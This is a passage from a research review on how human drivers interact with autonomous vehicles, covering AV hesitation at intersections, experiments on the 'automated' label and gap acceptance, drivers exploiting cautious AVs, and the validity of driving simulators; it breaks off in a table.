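This kind of analysis grew partly out of the study of conversation. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which applies it to robots in a transit space, describes it as treating interaction as a sequence of actions and examining small sections of data intensely. In traffic, a researcher might replay a few seconds many times and note when each vehicle slows, stops or moves forward. Each movement can be read as a response to the one before. If one car slows and the other starts to go, the second driver has evidently taken the slowing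 as an offer. If the first car then moves too, that movement withdraws the offer, regardless of what the car's software was calculating.

Brown (2024) writes in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine elements of movement to "make and accept offers", show urgency and make requests. If an AV moves at the wrong moment, other road users can therefore mistake its movement for an offer.

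The University of Copenhagen's most detailed example involves pedestrians, but it shows how an exchange over who goes first can break down. A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street where there was no crossing. An AV slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family finally accepted this apparent offer and began to cross, the car started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement. Gestures were still a problem in November 2026, when Waymo issued a recall over police hand signals.

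Brown's article, first published in The Conversation, also describes a wider tendency for self-driving cars to stop in the middle of the road as soon as their software detects a problem. Brown notes that this isn't always safe and can cause bigger problems.

In a later account, *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (Stockholm University, 2026), Brown describes a pattern seen at four-way intersections while filming AVs in the United States. The AV drives up to the intersection, stops and takes a long time to decide. Sometimes it sets off at the same moment as another car, then stops again, and the other driver can't tell whether it is going. A participant in the New York experiment described much the same behavior in San Francisco.

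Companies have defended halting as a safety measure. Cruise, which then ran robotaxis in San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for extended periods because of their safety design. Waymo also cited safety after one of its vehicles stopped in an intersection and held up traffic until staff moved it. The company said such events were infrequent relative to the distance its vehicles had driven.

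Some of this caution makes sense because human drivers do not always yield when they should. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 11 collisions, one real and ten simulated, in which another vehicle turned or crossed in front of a Waymo vehicle that had right of way. Waymo concluded that it may be safer for its vehicles to yield in such cases.

But an AV that stops is still part of the encounter. Hannah Pelikan, who studies videos of automated shuttles at Linköping University, told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". She argues that an AV should notice when people are making room for it and accelerate quickly to use the opening. An AV designed this way would still have to confirm that the other driver was making room, since the Braunschweig recordings showed that drivers also brake for other reasons.

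### What do the recordings leave out?

The sensor data suggest mostly smooth encounters with a slightly slow AV, while the videos show confusion. Both can be true because the two kinds of study select different encounters. The scenes used by Rahmani and colleagues last 20 s, and those from Argoverse last 11 s, so neither can contain a 30 s standoff. The PET figures include a pair of vehicles only if both pass the shared point within the recording. The averages therefore exclude the worst standoffs.

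The videos have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to post and watch rides in which something unusual happens. Seventy videos can show that a kind of misunderstanding occurs and how it unfolds, but not how often it occurs. Even the sensor data are not a fair sample of ordinary driving. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) points out that Argo AI selected its scenes for interesting interactions. Difficult encounters are therefore probably more common in those scenes than on the street.

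Small movements may also disappear from the data. Rahmani and colleagues smoothed the recorded speeds with a filter that kept changes lasting about two seconds or more. This removed sensor noise, but it could also have removed a short creep forward or a brief hesitation. Brown believes drivers read each other largely through such cues. In the experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, left-turning drivers were influenced by a slowing that lasted only two seconds in total.

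The recordings are least accurate for the movements of human drivers. In the raw Argoverse data, the recorded speeds of human-driven vehicles differed by an average of 3.3 m/s from the speeds calculated from their recorded positions. Li, Jiao and colleagues reduced this difference to 0.3 m/s by reconstructing the positions. The difference for AVs after reconstruction was 0.01 m/s.

Cleaning the data cannot recover what a driver saw or intended. A driver who waits at a stop sign may be yielding to the AV, looking at a phone or watching a cyclist the sensors missed. A driver who goes first may have taken the AV's slowing as an offer to let them go, or may not have noticed the AV at all. Rahmani and colleagues' explanation that drivers were uncertain about the AV is therefore a reasonable guess.

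### How far do the findings apply in 2026?

Much of the evidence comes from vehicles that no longer exist in the same form. The near-miss study dates the Argoverse recordings to 2021, though the data record for *A Comparative Conflict Resolution Dataset Derived from Argoverse-2* gives 2019 to 2023. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Argo AI closed in 2022. Waymo still operates, and Rahmani and colleagues used a version of its data released in April 2024, but the release date does not establish when the driving took place. Their comparison of fleets suggests that two companies' software can differ a great deal at the same kind of intersection, but it provides little evidence of how Waymo's vehicles drive now.

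Brown's account from February 2026 suggests that AVs still hesitated at four-way stops after those recordings were made. Brown draws on AVs currently in operation, but does not report how many encounters there were or which companies' vehicles hesitated.

A more recent incident shows that an AV's timing isn't always too cautious. On 7 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi attempted an unprotected left turn across several lanes of heavy traffic, and its passengers filmed themselves in alarm. Centro's *Waymo Robotaxi Tries to Cross 8 Lanes* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged the incident and was investigating it. Centro also notes that human drivers making such a turn often nudge forward to show that they want to cross. An AV that does the same moves into the path of oncoming drivers, who have to brake or steer around it if it has misjudged the gap. A single video that spread because it was alarming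 can't show that Waymo's vehicles have become more assertive in general.

In a letter to California's transport regulator, Waymo applied to add a new electric model, the Ojai, to its driverless service alongside the Jaguar. Drivers who have learned to expect certain behaviour from a white Jaguar with sensors on its roof will have to recognise the Ojai as well.

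## Do drivers act differently because they know a vehicle is automated?

In the Waymo and Lyft recordings, human drivers came through an all-way stop sooner after an AV than after another human driver. They may have recognised the AV and expected it to be careful, or they may have responded to how it drove without noticing that it was automated. The recordings are not enough to tell which, because the cars with sensors on their roofs also drove differently.

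An experiment can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the driving. The label is whatever tells participants that a vehicle is automated, such as a message, a sticker or a roof sensor. If the automated and ordinary vehicles move identically, as they did in the Leeds simulator, any difference in what participants do must come from the label. Using AVs that look like ordinary cars but drive differently isolates the effect of the driving.

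Participants' reactions to the label also depend on what they believe about AVs, and researchers often supply some of those beliefs in a briefing. If the briefing says that AVs are cautious, the experiment may measure the effect of that statement as well as the effect of the word "automated".

### The GATEway experiment at a give-way junction

The research company TRL led GATEway (Greenwich Automated Transport Environment), a British project on AVs in cities. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes a simulator experiment with 60 drivers aged 23 to 69. Before driving, they read that AVs avoid risks and obey traffic laws, and saw pictures of the laser sensor that distinguished the simulated AVs from other cars. The sensor was on a rack in half of the junction drives, which made it easy to spot, and directly on the roof in the other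 half.

Participants waited on the minor road at a crossroads and had to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h). The gaps between the cars grew from 0.5 to 6.5 s. AVs made up 20% of the stream in two drives and 80% in the other two. Every car drove the same way.

Participants pulled into a gap in 217 of the 240 drives, and they did not favor gaps in front of AVs. When one car in five was an AV, they pulled out in front of an AV in 20 of those 109 drives (18%). When one car in five was human-driven, they pulled out in front of a human-driven car in 19 of those 108 drives (18%). The rarer kind of car followed the same sizes of gap in both cases, so a preference for pulling out in front of AVs should have made the first percentage higher than the second.

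Participants did accept slightly smaller gaps when most of the cars were AVs, averaging 4.42 s compared with 4.62 s (p = 0.04). At 20 mph, the difference is less than 2 m. But the gaps they accepted in front of AVs were not significantly smaller than those in front of human-driven cars, as we would expect if they were relying on AVs to brake. Perhaps they noticed that there were many AVs without identifying whether the next car was one. The 0.2 s difference could also be due to chance, because the experiment included so many comparisons.

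The comparison between the two kinds of car was weak, though. The rarer kind followed only gaps of 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5 s, so a participant willing to accept a 3.5 s gap in front of a rare AV was never offered one. TRL acknowledges that the experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect a small effect.

Participants also made more false starts, pressing the accelerator without crossing, when AVs were rare and easy to recognise. One woman said she had been looking for self-driving vehicles because she thought she could pull out into a smaller gap in front of them. Drivers who are looking for AVs may start to go when they see one, then change their minds.

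In a second task, participants overtook a slow car on a dual carriageway and could pull out between two cars in the next lane. They pulled out in front of an AV in 36 of 240 drives (15%) and in front of a human-driven car in 9 of 120 (7.5%). Four people accounted for nearly half of these cases, so the difference is only weak evidence that drivers treat AVs differently. One of the four pulled out in front of every AV but never in front of a human-driven car, and explained that AVs "dropped back when you pull out", although the human-driven cars would have done the same.

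### A real car with a fake sensor

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) studied this question on a real road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men waited in their own cars at the exit of a car park while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. For safety, they didn't pull out. Instead, each man held up a hand and lowered it when he would no longer have pulled out in front of the Prius. The time the Prius still needed to reach him at that moment was his critical gap, the smallest gap he would accept.

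The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run. In some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel. In others it looked like an ordinary car, and the driver's hands were clearly visible. Later in each run, when participants followed the Prius, its average speed was 53.4 km/h as an AV and 52.3 km/h as an ordinary car, so the driver seems to have driven similarly in both cases.

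Participants indicated significantly smaller critical gaps when the Prius appeared to be automated (p = 0.001). This was already true before the researchers told them anything about how the AV behaved. Before the last three runs with the AV, nine participants read that it drove very safely and could predict what other road users would do. Their average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 s, a difference of about 14 m at 40 km/h, and the drop immediately after reading was significant (p = 0.042). Eight others read that the AV sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average hardly changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 s.

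Participants said the warning didn't worry them because somebody was sitting in the car and could take over. They might have been more careful around an empty AV.

Practice may explain part of the difference between the AV and the ordinary car. Each participant began with a trial run with the ordinary car, then did three more runs with it and six with the AV. Three runs each would give at most 54 measurements with the ordinary car, but Soni and colleagues analysed 69, so they seem to have included the trial run. If participants were more cautious on their first attempt, including that run would have raised the average for the ordinary car. Practice may also explain part of the change after the favourable text, which came late in the experiment, although the group that read the warning had just as much practice and barely changed.

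Other parts of the test suggest that participants trusted the AV to react. After overtaking the Prius, they pulled back in closer ahead of it when it appeared to be automated, but when following it, they kept about the same distance whether or not it appeared automated. Soni and colleagues point out that a driver behind the AV controls the distance, while a driver who pulls in ahead leaves that to the AV. A driver who pulls out in front of an AV at a junction also relies on it to react.

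### What if the driver is in a hurry?

Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, gave 17 participants in a simulator a reason to take a risk. Participants stopped at intersections and had to merge into traffic travelling at 50 km/h. Only one gap was large enough to use, and it was so small that the car behind it would have to brake. At half of the intersections, that car was an AV. The researchers told participants that AVs drove defensively to avoid collisions, but all the cars behaved identically.

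In one part of the experiment, participants could take their time. In another, they earned extra money if they finished within a time limit. The table shows how often they merged into the gap.

| | AV behind the gap | Human driver behind the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Time limit | 89.0% | 69.4% |

Under time pressure, participants were more willing to merge in front of the AV (p = 0.002). Without time pressure, they merged in front of the AV slightly less often, but with only 85 decisions for each kind of vehicle, the difference could easily be chance. Participants seem to have acted on the label only when they had something to gain by doing so.

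The p-value makes the result look more certain than it is, because the test treated 168 decisions by 17 people as if they were independent. A few bold participants could account for much of the difference. Trende and colleagues warn that participants relied on an unjustified expectation, since the AVs were no more defensive than the other cars. On a real road, the same mistake could cause a crash if an AV's sensors failed or the AV reacted more slowly than the driver expected.

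### What do drivers expect at a narrow passage?

In the Leeds simulator, labelling a vehicle as automated made no difference to how Li and colleagues' participants rated their encounters with it at narrow passages. Either driver may have a claim to go first there, so what each expects the other to do matters more than it does at a junction, where drivers on the minor road know they have to wait for a gap.

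Researchers at Ulm University in Germany found that the difference in how drivers responded to AVs and human-driven cars depended on how clearly the other vehicle signalled. In linked simulators, a member of the research team controlled both the vehicles presented as AVs and those presented as human-driven, and made each one yield or insist on going first, either clearly or ambiguously. Participants had very different expectations of the two kinds of vehicle, but when the signals were clear, they took about as long to get through the passage with either kind.

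Participants also met ambiguous vehicles six times, three of them AVs and three human-driven. Passing times improved over the encounters with AVs but not over those with human drivers. Perhaps participants expected each AV to behave like the last one, but expected human drivers to differ from one another. If so, the label affects how drivers learn as well as what they first expect.

In 2024, Miller, Zgonnikov and colleagues presented *Analyzing Driver Decision-Making in Narrow Passages* at TeaP, a conference for experimental psychologists. In each of 240 trials, participants in their experiment watched a video of a vehicle approaching a narrow passage and pressed a key for "drive" or "wait". The vehicle was automated or human-driven, travelled at 25 or 50 km/h and had a time to arrival of 4, 6 or 8 s. Each participant saw each of the 12 combinations 20 times.

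These values help show whether participants judged by time or by distance. A vehicle that is 8 s away at 25 km/h and one that is 4 s away at 50 km/h are both about 56 m from the passage. If participants treated the two vehicles alike, they would be judging by distance.

In their abstract, Miller and colleagues describe the design but report no results. They propose analysing the decisions with drift-diffusion models, like those for left turns. In such a model, the label could shift the starting point, so that a driver leans towards going before judging the gap, or it could lower the critical gap. A shifted starting point should affect quick decisions most, because a driver who takes longer gathers more evidence about the gap.

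According to Ulm University's announcement of a lecture by the psychologist Martin Baumann, who also worked on the TeaP experiment, drivers expect AVs to be more defensive than people, and critical situations can arise when an AV violates this expectation. An AV that claims priority may therefore have to signal this more clearly than a human driver would.

### How do drivers think AVs should behave?

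Drivers' expectations of an AV may differ from the behaviour they would find acceptable. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026), in *Transportation Research Part F*, surveyed 103 British drivers about acceptability and perceived safety. Participants watched simulated conflicts at places without signals, in which the AV had priority, the human driver had priority, or priority was unclear. The vehicles' paths either crossed or wove together, and the AV drove either aggressively or defensively.

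Participants wanted the AV to go first when it had priority and to drive defensively when the human driver had priority. They generally also preferred defensive driving when priority was unclear, but found aggressive driving acceptable where paths crossed at low speed. Their annual mileage also seemed to influence these preferences, though not in a consistent direction.

These answers suggest that AVs should not always yield, and Zhou and colleagues recommend that AVs adapt to the situation. The New York participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues likewise felt most relaxed with an AV that adapted to them. But somebody watching a video loses no time by letting an AV go first. The survey shows what drivers consider proper, but a driver who is late for work may still pull out in front of an AV that has priority.

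Drivers who share the road with AVs are less united in their priorities. For *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles' Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users*, presented at TeaP in 2026, Hauber, Preis and Engeln interviewed 28 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in San Francisco. Only 42% of the drivers put defensive behaviour first, compared with 77% of the pedestrians and all the cyclists. Drivers cared more about predictability and keeping traffic moving. However, the groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 drivers, 13 pedestrians and 3 cyclists, which would make the 42% five people.

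### Will drivers take advantage of cautious AVs?

If an AV always gives way to avoid a crash, a driver who knows this can go first every time. Trende and colleagues trace this idea to a study of pedestrians and AVs based on the game of chicken, in which two players head for each other and the one who gives way loses. A player who is certain the other will give way does best by going ahead. An AV can't credibly threaten to keep going, because its makers would be very unlikely to let it hit somebody to defend its priority.

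A simple calculation shows what the argument assumes. Let p be the driver's estimate of the chance that the other vehicle will give way, G the benefit of going first and C the cost of a crash. Going pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + G)

If a crash is 999 times as bad as waiting, the driver has to be more than 99.9% sure that the AV will yield before going first. If the driver is in a hurry and waiting is three times as bad, 99.7% is enough, which allows three times as much doubt. Real drivers don't make this calculation, but it may explain why a time limit had such a large effect on Trende and colleagues' participants, who also had little to lose from a simulated crash.

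Human drivers also nearly always brake to avoid a crash, which weakens the argument. Under time pressure, participants merged in front of human drivers in 69.4% of cases. Labelling a vehicle as automated can only add to this existing willingness to merge, and it adds nothing if the driver doesn't recognise the AV or doubts that it will react.

There is a good deal of evidence that some people intend to exploit AVs. TRL cites a 2016 study by Tennant and colleagues in which some people saw opportunities to "bully" AVs. Several of TRL's own participants said they would pull out in front of an AV if they were in a rush, and one predicted that other drivers would continually cut in front of anybody who owned a recognisable AV. Participants who met the disguised Volkswagen on a test track sometimes went ahead just to see what it would do.

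There is less evidence that drivers act on such intentions. Most of TRL's participants said the type of vehicle had not affected their decisions, and at the junction they pulled out in front of AVs no more readily than in front of other cars. The Argoverse recordings also showed no significant difference between how soon drivers proceeded after an AV and after a human-driven vehicle.

Reports from streets where AVs operate suggest that some drivers behave aggressively around them. Drivers in San Francisco told Hauber and colleagues that they exploited overly cautious AVs, for example by cutting in. The Minnesota Department of Transportation commissioned a study of driver behaviour after anecdotes about aggressive following and overtaking near a slow automated shuttle in Rochester. These reports don't show how common such behaviour is or whether knowing that the vehicle was automated caused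 it, since drivers also lose patience with slow vehicles driven by people.

Drivers may also find it harder to exploit AVs in San Francisco than the argument assumes. Hauber and colleagues rode in AVs there 11 times and watched them from the kerb twice. They found the AVs consistently defensive towards pedestrians and cyclists but more assertive towards other vehicles. They judged three of the assertive manoeuvres critical for safety, including tight passes at narrow places. Such a manoeuvre could badly surprise a driver who expects every AV to yield.

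### Why do the experiments disagree?

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether participants are briefed about AVs. They note that Soni and colleagues and Trende and colleagues gave participants information about AVs and found an effect, while several studies that gave none did not. Their own overtaking experiment fits this pattern. The oncoming car was labelled an AV in one session, and in the other the experimenter pretended to drive it, as in Leeds. The label did not significantly affect whether participants overtook (p = 0.25).

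Briefings can't be the whole explanation. TRL told its participants that AVs were cautious but found little effect, as did Trende and colleagues when there was no time limit. In the Dutch field test, critical gaps were already smaller before participants read either text. A briefing probably matters most when drivers can use what it tells them, for example when they are in a hurry and have been told that an AV will brake.

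A difference in overall trust can't explain why Soni and colleagues' participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the AV than in front of the ordinary car, because they trusted the two versions of the Prius about equally. Participants who trusted the AV more did tend to accept smaller gaps in front of it, with correlations of −0.34 among the more aggressive drivers and −0.37 among the less aggressive. But among the less aggressive drivers the correlation was almost as strong for the ordinary car (−0.32), which suggests that it partly reflects general confidence. Participants may have had a more specific belief about the AV, for example that it would brake faster.

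How drivers respond to AVs also depends on their driving style. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 video study by Ma and Zhang. In that study, aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious about AVs than about human drivers, but were also more likely to take advantage of AVs. Defensive drivers treated AVs and human drivers alike. TRL's participants described themselves as mostly patient and careful, which may be one reason so few exploited the AVs.

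Nearly all these participants were also new to AVs. One TRL participant said they wouldn't know how to react to a self-driving car, but would "just pull out" if they were in a hurry and knew that it would brake. Experience could teach drivers that AVs will brake, or that some don't give way. A session of an hour or two, in which the AV drives exactly like the other cars, can't show which they would learn.

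In traffic, drivers can learn to connect the label with a way of driving, so researchers also need to study the two together. Reddy and colleagues had 114 people drive in a simulator through four kinds of traffic. One contained only human-driven cars, and in the others half of the vehicles were AVs:

- Recognisable AVs drove like the human-driven cars, which isolates the label.
- Unrecognisable AVs had their own driving style, which isolates the driving.
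- Recognisable AVs had their own driving style, which combines the two.

The AVs drove either more defensively, aiming to stay 3.5 s behind the vehicle ahead, or less defensively, aiming for 1.5 s. Participants had to stop at T-intersections and find a gap in the traffic on the major road. Reddy and colleagues then used the participants' choices in a computer simulation of traffic to estimate how long drivers on the minor road would have to wait.

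Delays grew as the share of AVs rose. They were longest with less defensive AVs that drivers could recognise, and with large numbers of more defensive AVs. A simulation that assumed drivers treated AVs like any other car underestimated the delay by up to 75%. At least in some kinds of traffic, participants seem to have held back around AVs rather than mainly exploiting them, which should have made delays shorter than the simulation predicted.

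## How well do simulator results hold on real roads?

Reddy and colleagues predicted traffic delays from people's choices in a simulator, and most evidence on how drivers respond to AVs also comes from simulators. Researchers judge a simulator to have relative validity if an effect goes in the same direction as on the road, and absolute validity if the effect is also the same size.

*Cross-Study Research on Utility and Validity of Driving Simulator* (Matowicki and Přibyl, 2017) describes an experiment that met only the first standard. At the entrance to a Dutch village, drivers slowed by 25.7% in the simulator and by 8.6% on the road.

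Relative validity is enough for some purposes, such as choosing between two signals, where an engineer only has to know which works better. But deciding how many metres before a narrow passage an AV should signal requires absolute validity, because a distance that is enough in a simulator could leave a real driver too little room to brake.

### How closely does simulated driving match real driving?

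Wynne, Beanland and Salmon's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons between simulators and real roads. The simulator achieved relative or absolute validity in about half of them, and its results were not valid in a third. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

Researchers have checked speed more than almost anything else. Matowicki and Přibyl conclude that simulators generally reproduce differences in speed but not the speeds themselves. Simulator speeds can be too low or too high, so no single correction can convert them to road speeds. In one study, drivers were 5 to 10 km/h slower in the simulator even where the two sets of speeds matched best. In another, drivers trying to reach a set speed with the speedometer covered went about 25 km/h faster in the simulator than on the road.

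Matowicki and Přibyl consider simulators good enough for most research. That is rather generous, because in one of the studies they list, on night-time roadworks, the simulator met neither standard. They also warn that a simulator that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another.

Drivers tend to keep a less steady lane position in simulators than in real cars, according to several studies in the same review. Some participants in the Leeds experiment crashed because they had stopped too close to the centre of the road, and a few of them might have positioned a real car better.

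Zöller, Abendroth and Bruder (2019), in *Driver behaviour validity in driving simulators*, found that drivers about to turn at urban intersections drove faster, braked harder and began braking significantly later in the simulator than on the road. The two settings differed most at intersections where the driver did not have right of way, which Zöller and colleagues take as evidence that validity depends on the situation. This is awkward for research on AVs, because the experiments are usually about who has to give way.

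Some drivers in the Munich simulator braked too early for the AV's rule for timing its signal to work. This would happen more often on real roads if drivers brake even earlier there.

Other comparisons at intersections are more favourable to simulators. Boda, Dozza and colleagues ran the same experiment on a test track and in a simulated copy of it (*Modelling how drivers respond to a bicyclist crossing their path*). Drivers began braking for the cyclist in the same way in both, though they released the accelerator and controlled their deceleration differently. A validation study for Florida's transport department (FDOT) also found similar driving and similar patterns of risk at a real intersection and in its simulated version.

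The studies by Zöller and Boda can both be right. A driver who sees a cyclist crossing ahead has an obvious reason to brake, while a driver preparing to turn has more freedom to decide when to brake. A test track may also be artificial in some of the same ways as a simulator.

The closest comparison for gap judgements concerns overtaking. Llorca and Farah (2016), in *Passing Behavior on Two-Lane Roads*, compared drivers on Spanish country roads with 100 drivers in an Israeli simulator. Drivers overtaking a car spent about as long in the opposite lane in both settings, 7.2 s on the road and 6.7 s in the simulator. They also accepted broadly similar gaps, but small ones were more common in the simulator, so the estimated critical gap was smaller there.

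The difference in safety margin was much larger. After overtaking a car, drivers on the road had an average of 9.4 s before they met the next oncoming vehicle, compared with 3.4 s in the simulator. Part of this difference arose because the simulator never offered a gap longer than 31 s. But margins were still shorter in the simulator when Llorca and Farah looked only at cases with less than 10 s to spare. The simulator drivers were eight years younger on average and came from another country, which may explain some of the rest.

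### Which findings repeat with real vehicles?

No study found so far has tested the same encounter both in a simulator and with a real AV in open traffic. The closest substitute is to compare experiments that different researchers designed for different purposes.

| Encounter | Evidence compared | What repeats | What shrinks | Not tested in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage | Simulators in Munich and Leeds; disguised car on a test track (Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues) | Drivers mostly go when the AV gives way and wait when it claims priority | Waiting for an AV that claims priority: 81–93% in Leeds, 74% on the track. Effect on trust: clear in Leeds, not detectable on the track | Lateral offset alone, display alone, false signals |
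| Left turn | Simulated AVs and other cars (Zgonnikov and colleagues); recordings of human drivers at a real junction (Peng and colleagues) | Both time and distance help predict who turns | Unknown, because the gaps and measures differ | Brief slowing or speeding-up by an AV |
| External display | Munich simulator; shuttles in Austrian traffic (Mirnig and colleagues) | Encounters go somewhat better with a display | The benefit: shorter passing times and fewer crashes in the simulator, a small reduction in conflicts in traffic | Decision time, false signals |

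The narrow passage is the best-supported of the three. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues say that their results validate the Munich findings in a realistic setting, including the advice that an AV should signal with both its movement and a display. Their results support the general direction of the Munich findings but not that advice, because the disguised car never used a cautious or assertive approach without the matching display.

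The agreement between track and simulator results is also weaker evidence than it looks, because track participants, like simulator participants, had explanations and practice. If these make drivers respond more consistently, they would do so in both settings.

The real-road evidence on left turns doesn't include the encounter that matters most, in which a driver waits to turn across the path of an AV with priority. Peng and colleagues recorded drivers facing other human drivers. Rahmani and colleagues studied AVs, but at all-way stops, where the oncoming AV has no such priority. Researchers could at least compare how the same people turn on a road and in a simulator. For *Observation of Gap Acceptance During Intersection Approach*, 23 participants drove a car fitted with measuring equipment ten times round a block, turning left through ordinary traffic at four intersections. Having them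 drive a simulated copy of that route would show whether they accept smaller gaps when no real car is coming.

The benefit of displays drops most clearly from the simulator to real roads, but the comparison isn't fair. Most of the shuttles' encounters went well even with the display off, so the display had little to improve.

### Why might drivers behave differently in a simulator?

The most obvious reason is that nobody can get hurt, which should make drivers accept smaller gaps, brake later and crash more. The crash figures are certainly unrealistic. When the oncoming vehicle kept going in the Leeds simulator, participants crashed in 84 of 640 drives, or 13%. Rettenmaier and Bengler cite a German study that found 7.6 accidents per million kilometres at narrowings built into the road. For a narrowing 100 m long, this is about one accident in 1.3 million passages. Even if only one passage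 in a thousand involved a conflict with an oncoming car, about one conflict in 1,300 would end in a crash.

Simulators cause some stress. Matowicki and Přibyl describe a study in which drivers' heart rate and skin conductance were similar in a simulator and on the road, except that women's heart rates changed less in the simulator. But a simulated near miss can startle drivers without stopping them from taking the same risk again.

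Simulators also give weak cues to speed and distance. *The validity of a low cost simulator* explains that the flow of the scene past a moving driver helps the driver compare distances and estimate the time to contact, but can't by itself convey absolute speed or distance. It also cites research in which people underestimated their own speed in simulated environments. Drivers in a simulator may therefore reach a narrow passage sooner than they intended, with less time to respond to the AV.

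The oncoming AV is also harder to judge in a simulator. Rettenmaier and Bengler acknowledge that their screens lacked depth and may have distorted participants' sense of distance. Braking is difficult to see from the front even on a real road, so a flat screen probably makes it seem less effective as a signal than it is. The screen affects lateral offsets and bright displays less, which would exaggerate their advantage over braking. On real roads, weather can also affect how visible a display is. On the test track, direct sunlight made the disguised car's display harder to see, although participants could still read it from close up.

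Research for the U.S. Department of Transportation found that the choice of simulator often mattered less than the detail in the virtual road. A moving platform made little difference in the scenarios tested, which seldom involved strong braking or cornering forces.

Repetition makes drivers quicker and more confident. In the 2021 Munich experiment, passing times fell significantly from the first meeting with each version of the AV to the second, and again from the second to the third. An average over all three meetings therefore understates how long drivers would hesitate the first time. Repetition doesn't seem to affect the comparison between signals, because they ranked in the same order at every meeting. Nine of the 24 participants on the test track said they felt unsure or unsafe at first but became more confident as they got used to the car.

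Drivers also learn to trust the AV's signals with practice, which makes a false signal more dangerous. Drivers meeting an AV for the first time might wait longer and crash less often.

Instructing participants beforehand mostly improves a display's results, because drivers don't have to work out what a signal means while approaching a gap. Even a general briefing can help. Rettenmaier and Bengler told participants that the experiment was about an AV communicating right of way, so they knew to look for a signal. Drivers who met the Austrian shuttles had no such preparation, which may be another reason the display helped them less.

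A scripted AV that doesn't react to participants produces too many crashes and makes claiming priority look more effective than it is, since participants can learn that the AV never yields. The hidden driver on the test track did yield, and participants waited for her less often than the Leeds participants waited for a scripted vehicle. A script can also hide standoffs. The Leeds AV drove on after a short wait, whereas two cautious vehicles on a street might wait much longer. Azimi and Tavakoli (2025), in *Simulation for All*, warn that findings from simulators with preprogrammed road users may not carry over to real traffic, especially findings about trust, perceived safety and obedience to traffic rules.

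Test tracks avoid some of these problems, but the cars on them move slowly. A car takes almost 10 s to cover 30 m at 11 km/h, compared with 3.6 s at 30 km/h. Participants on the track had far more time to read the display, change their minds and stop, so the experiment probably overstates how well drivers would understand the signals at normal speeds and understates the danger of a mistake. The low speed may also have encouraged participants to test the car, which would make its claims of priority look less effective. A difference between simulator and track results could therefore come from the limits of either method.

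### Can two drivers in one simulator solve the problem?

Coupled simulators replace the scripted vehicle with another participant. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) used one to study how two drivers settle who goes first when neither has right of way. On a screen, nine pairs of participants watched from above as two cars approached a point where their lanes merged. They controlled only the accelerator and brake. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed, ten times each. In every combination, the cars would have collided if neither driver had changed speed.

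The drivers collided in 28 of the 990 trials. When neither car had an advantage, each side went first about half the time, and the pairs usually took longest to get off their collision course. In five of the ten other combinations, the same side went first every time, whoever was driving.

Siebinga and colleagues summarised the outcomes with the equation

log odds that the left car goes first = −0.32 + 1.15 × h − 3.41 × v

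When both cars are travelling at the same speed and the left car would be 4 m ahead at the merge point if they kept their speeds, the left car goes first in about 99% of trials. When it has the same projected lead but is 0.8 m/s faster, it goes first in about 82%. The extra speed seems to reduce its chance of going first because the faster car generally started further back and had yet to catch up. Drivers apparently gave some weight to who was in front at the time, as well as to who would reach the merge point first.

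If starting positions largely decide the outcome, even a small difference in when two vehicles arrive could be mistaken for an effect of the AV's signal in an experiment. The recordings also show drivers choosing an acceleration, holding it for a while and then choosing again. This doesn't fit the assumption, common in AV planners, that people continuously work out their best response.

Researchers can use the same recordings to build better simulated drivers. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) compares the recordings with a computer model in which each driver makes a plan, communicates through movement, forms beliefs about the other driver and responds to perceived risk. A simulated vehicle controlled by such a model could react to each participant while using the same model for all of them.

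Coupled simulators do not recreate the danger of a real road. Siebinga and colleagues penalized each collision with a 20 s delay, longer than a whole trial, and Llorca and Farah also suggest rewards and penalties to discourage risk-taking. But a delay is a mild substitute for a crash. The drivers in the Siebinga study were also asked to keep their initial speed, and the steering wheel vibrated when they didn't.

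Researchers have since put pairs of drivers into more familiar situations. In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025), two people wearing headsets drove through a four-way intersection without signs. Traffic lights further back were timed so that the two were likely to meet, but after that they drove freely. Queues and three-way deadlocks are harder to reproduce because most of the shared simulators that Azimi and Tavakoli reviewed have room for only two people.

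### How should researchers evaluate an AV that responds?

When a simulator uses an AV that responds to the driver instead of following a script, researchers need to measure more than who went first. Scarì and colleagues propose measuring four aspects of an encounter. They tried this on a motorway merge, using a version of the planner by Sadigh and colleagues that chooses the AV's movements by predicting the driver's response. Twenty participants, in ten pairs, wore headsets and drove 40 trials each. The other vehicle was the AV in half of the trials, but the researchers told participants that they would meet only each other, which kept expectations about AVs from affecting the results.

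| Part of the framework | What it covers | Measure in the merging study | The AV compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | How the encounter makes the driver feel, including trust and safety | Buttons for reporting perceived safety while driving | Participants felt safe less often |
| Perception | Whether the driver finds the AV understandable and its behaviour appropriate | Questionnaire about cars of different colours | 13 of 20 noticed differences, and several called the AVs unpredictable or aggressive |
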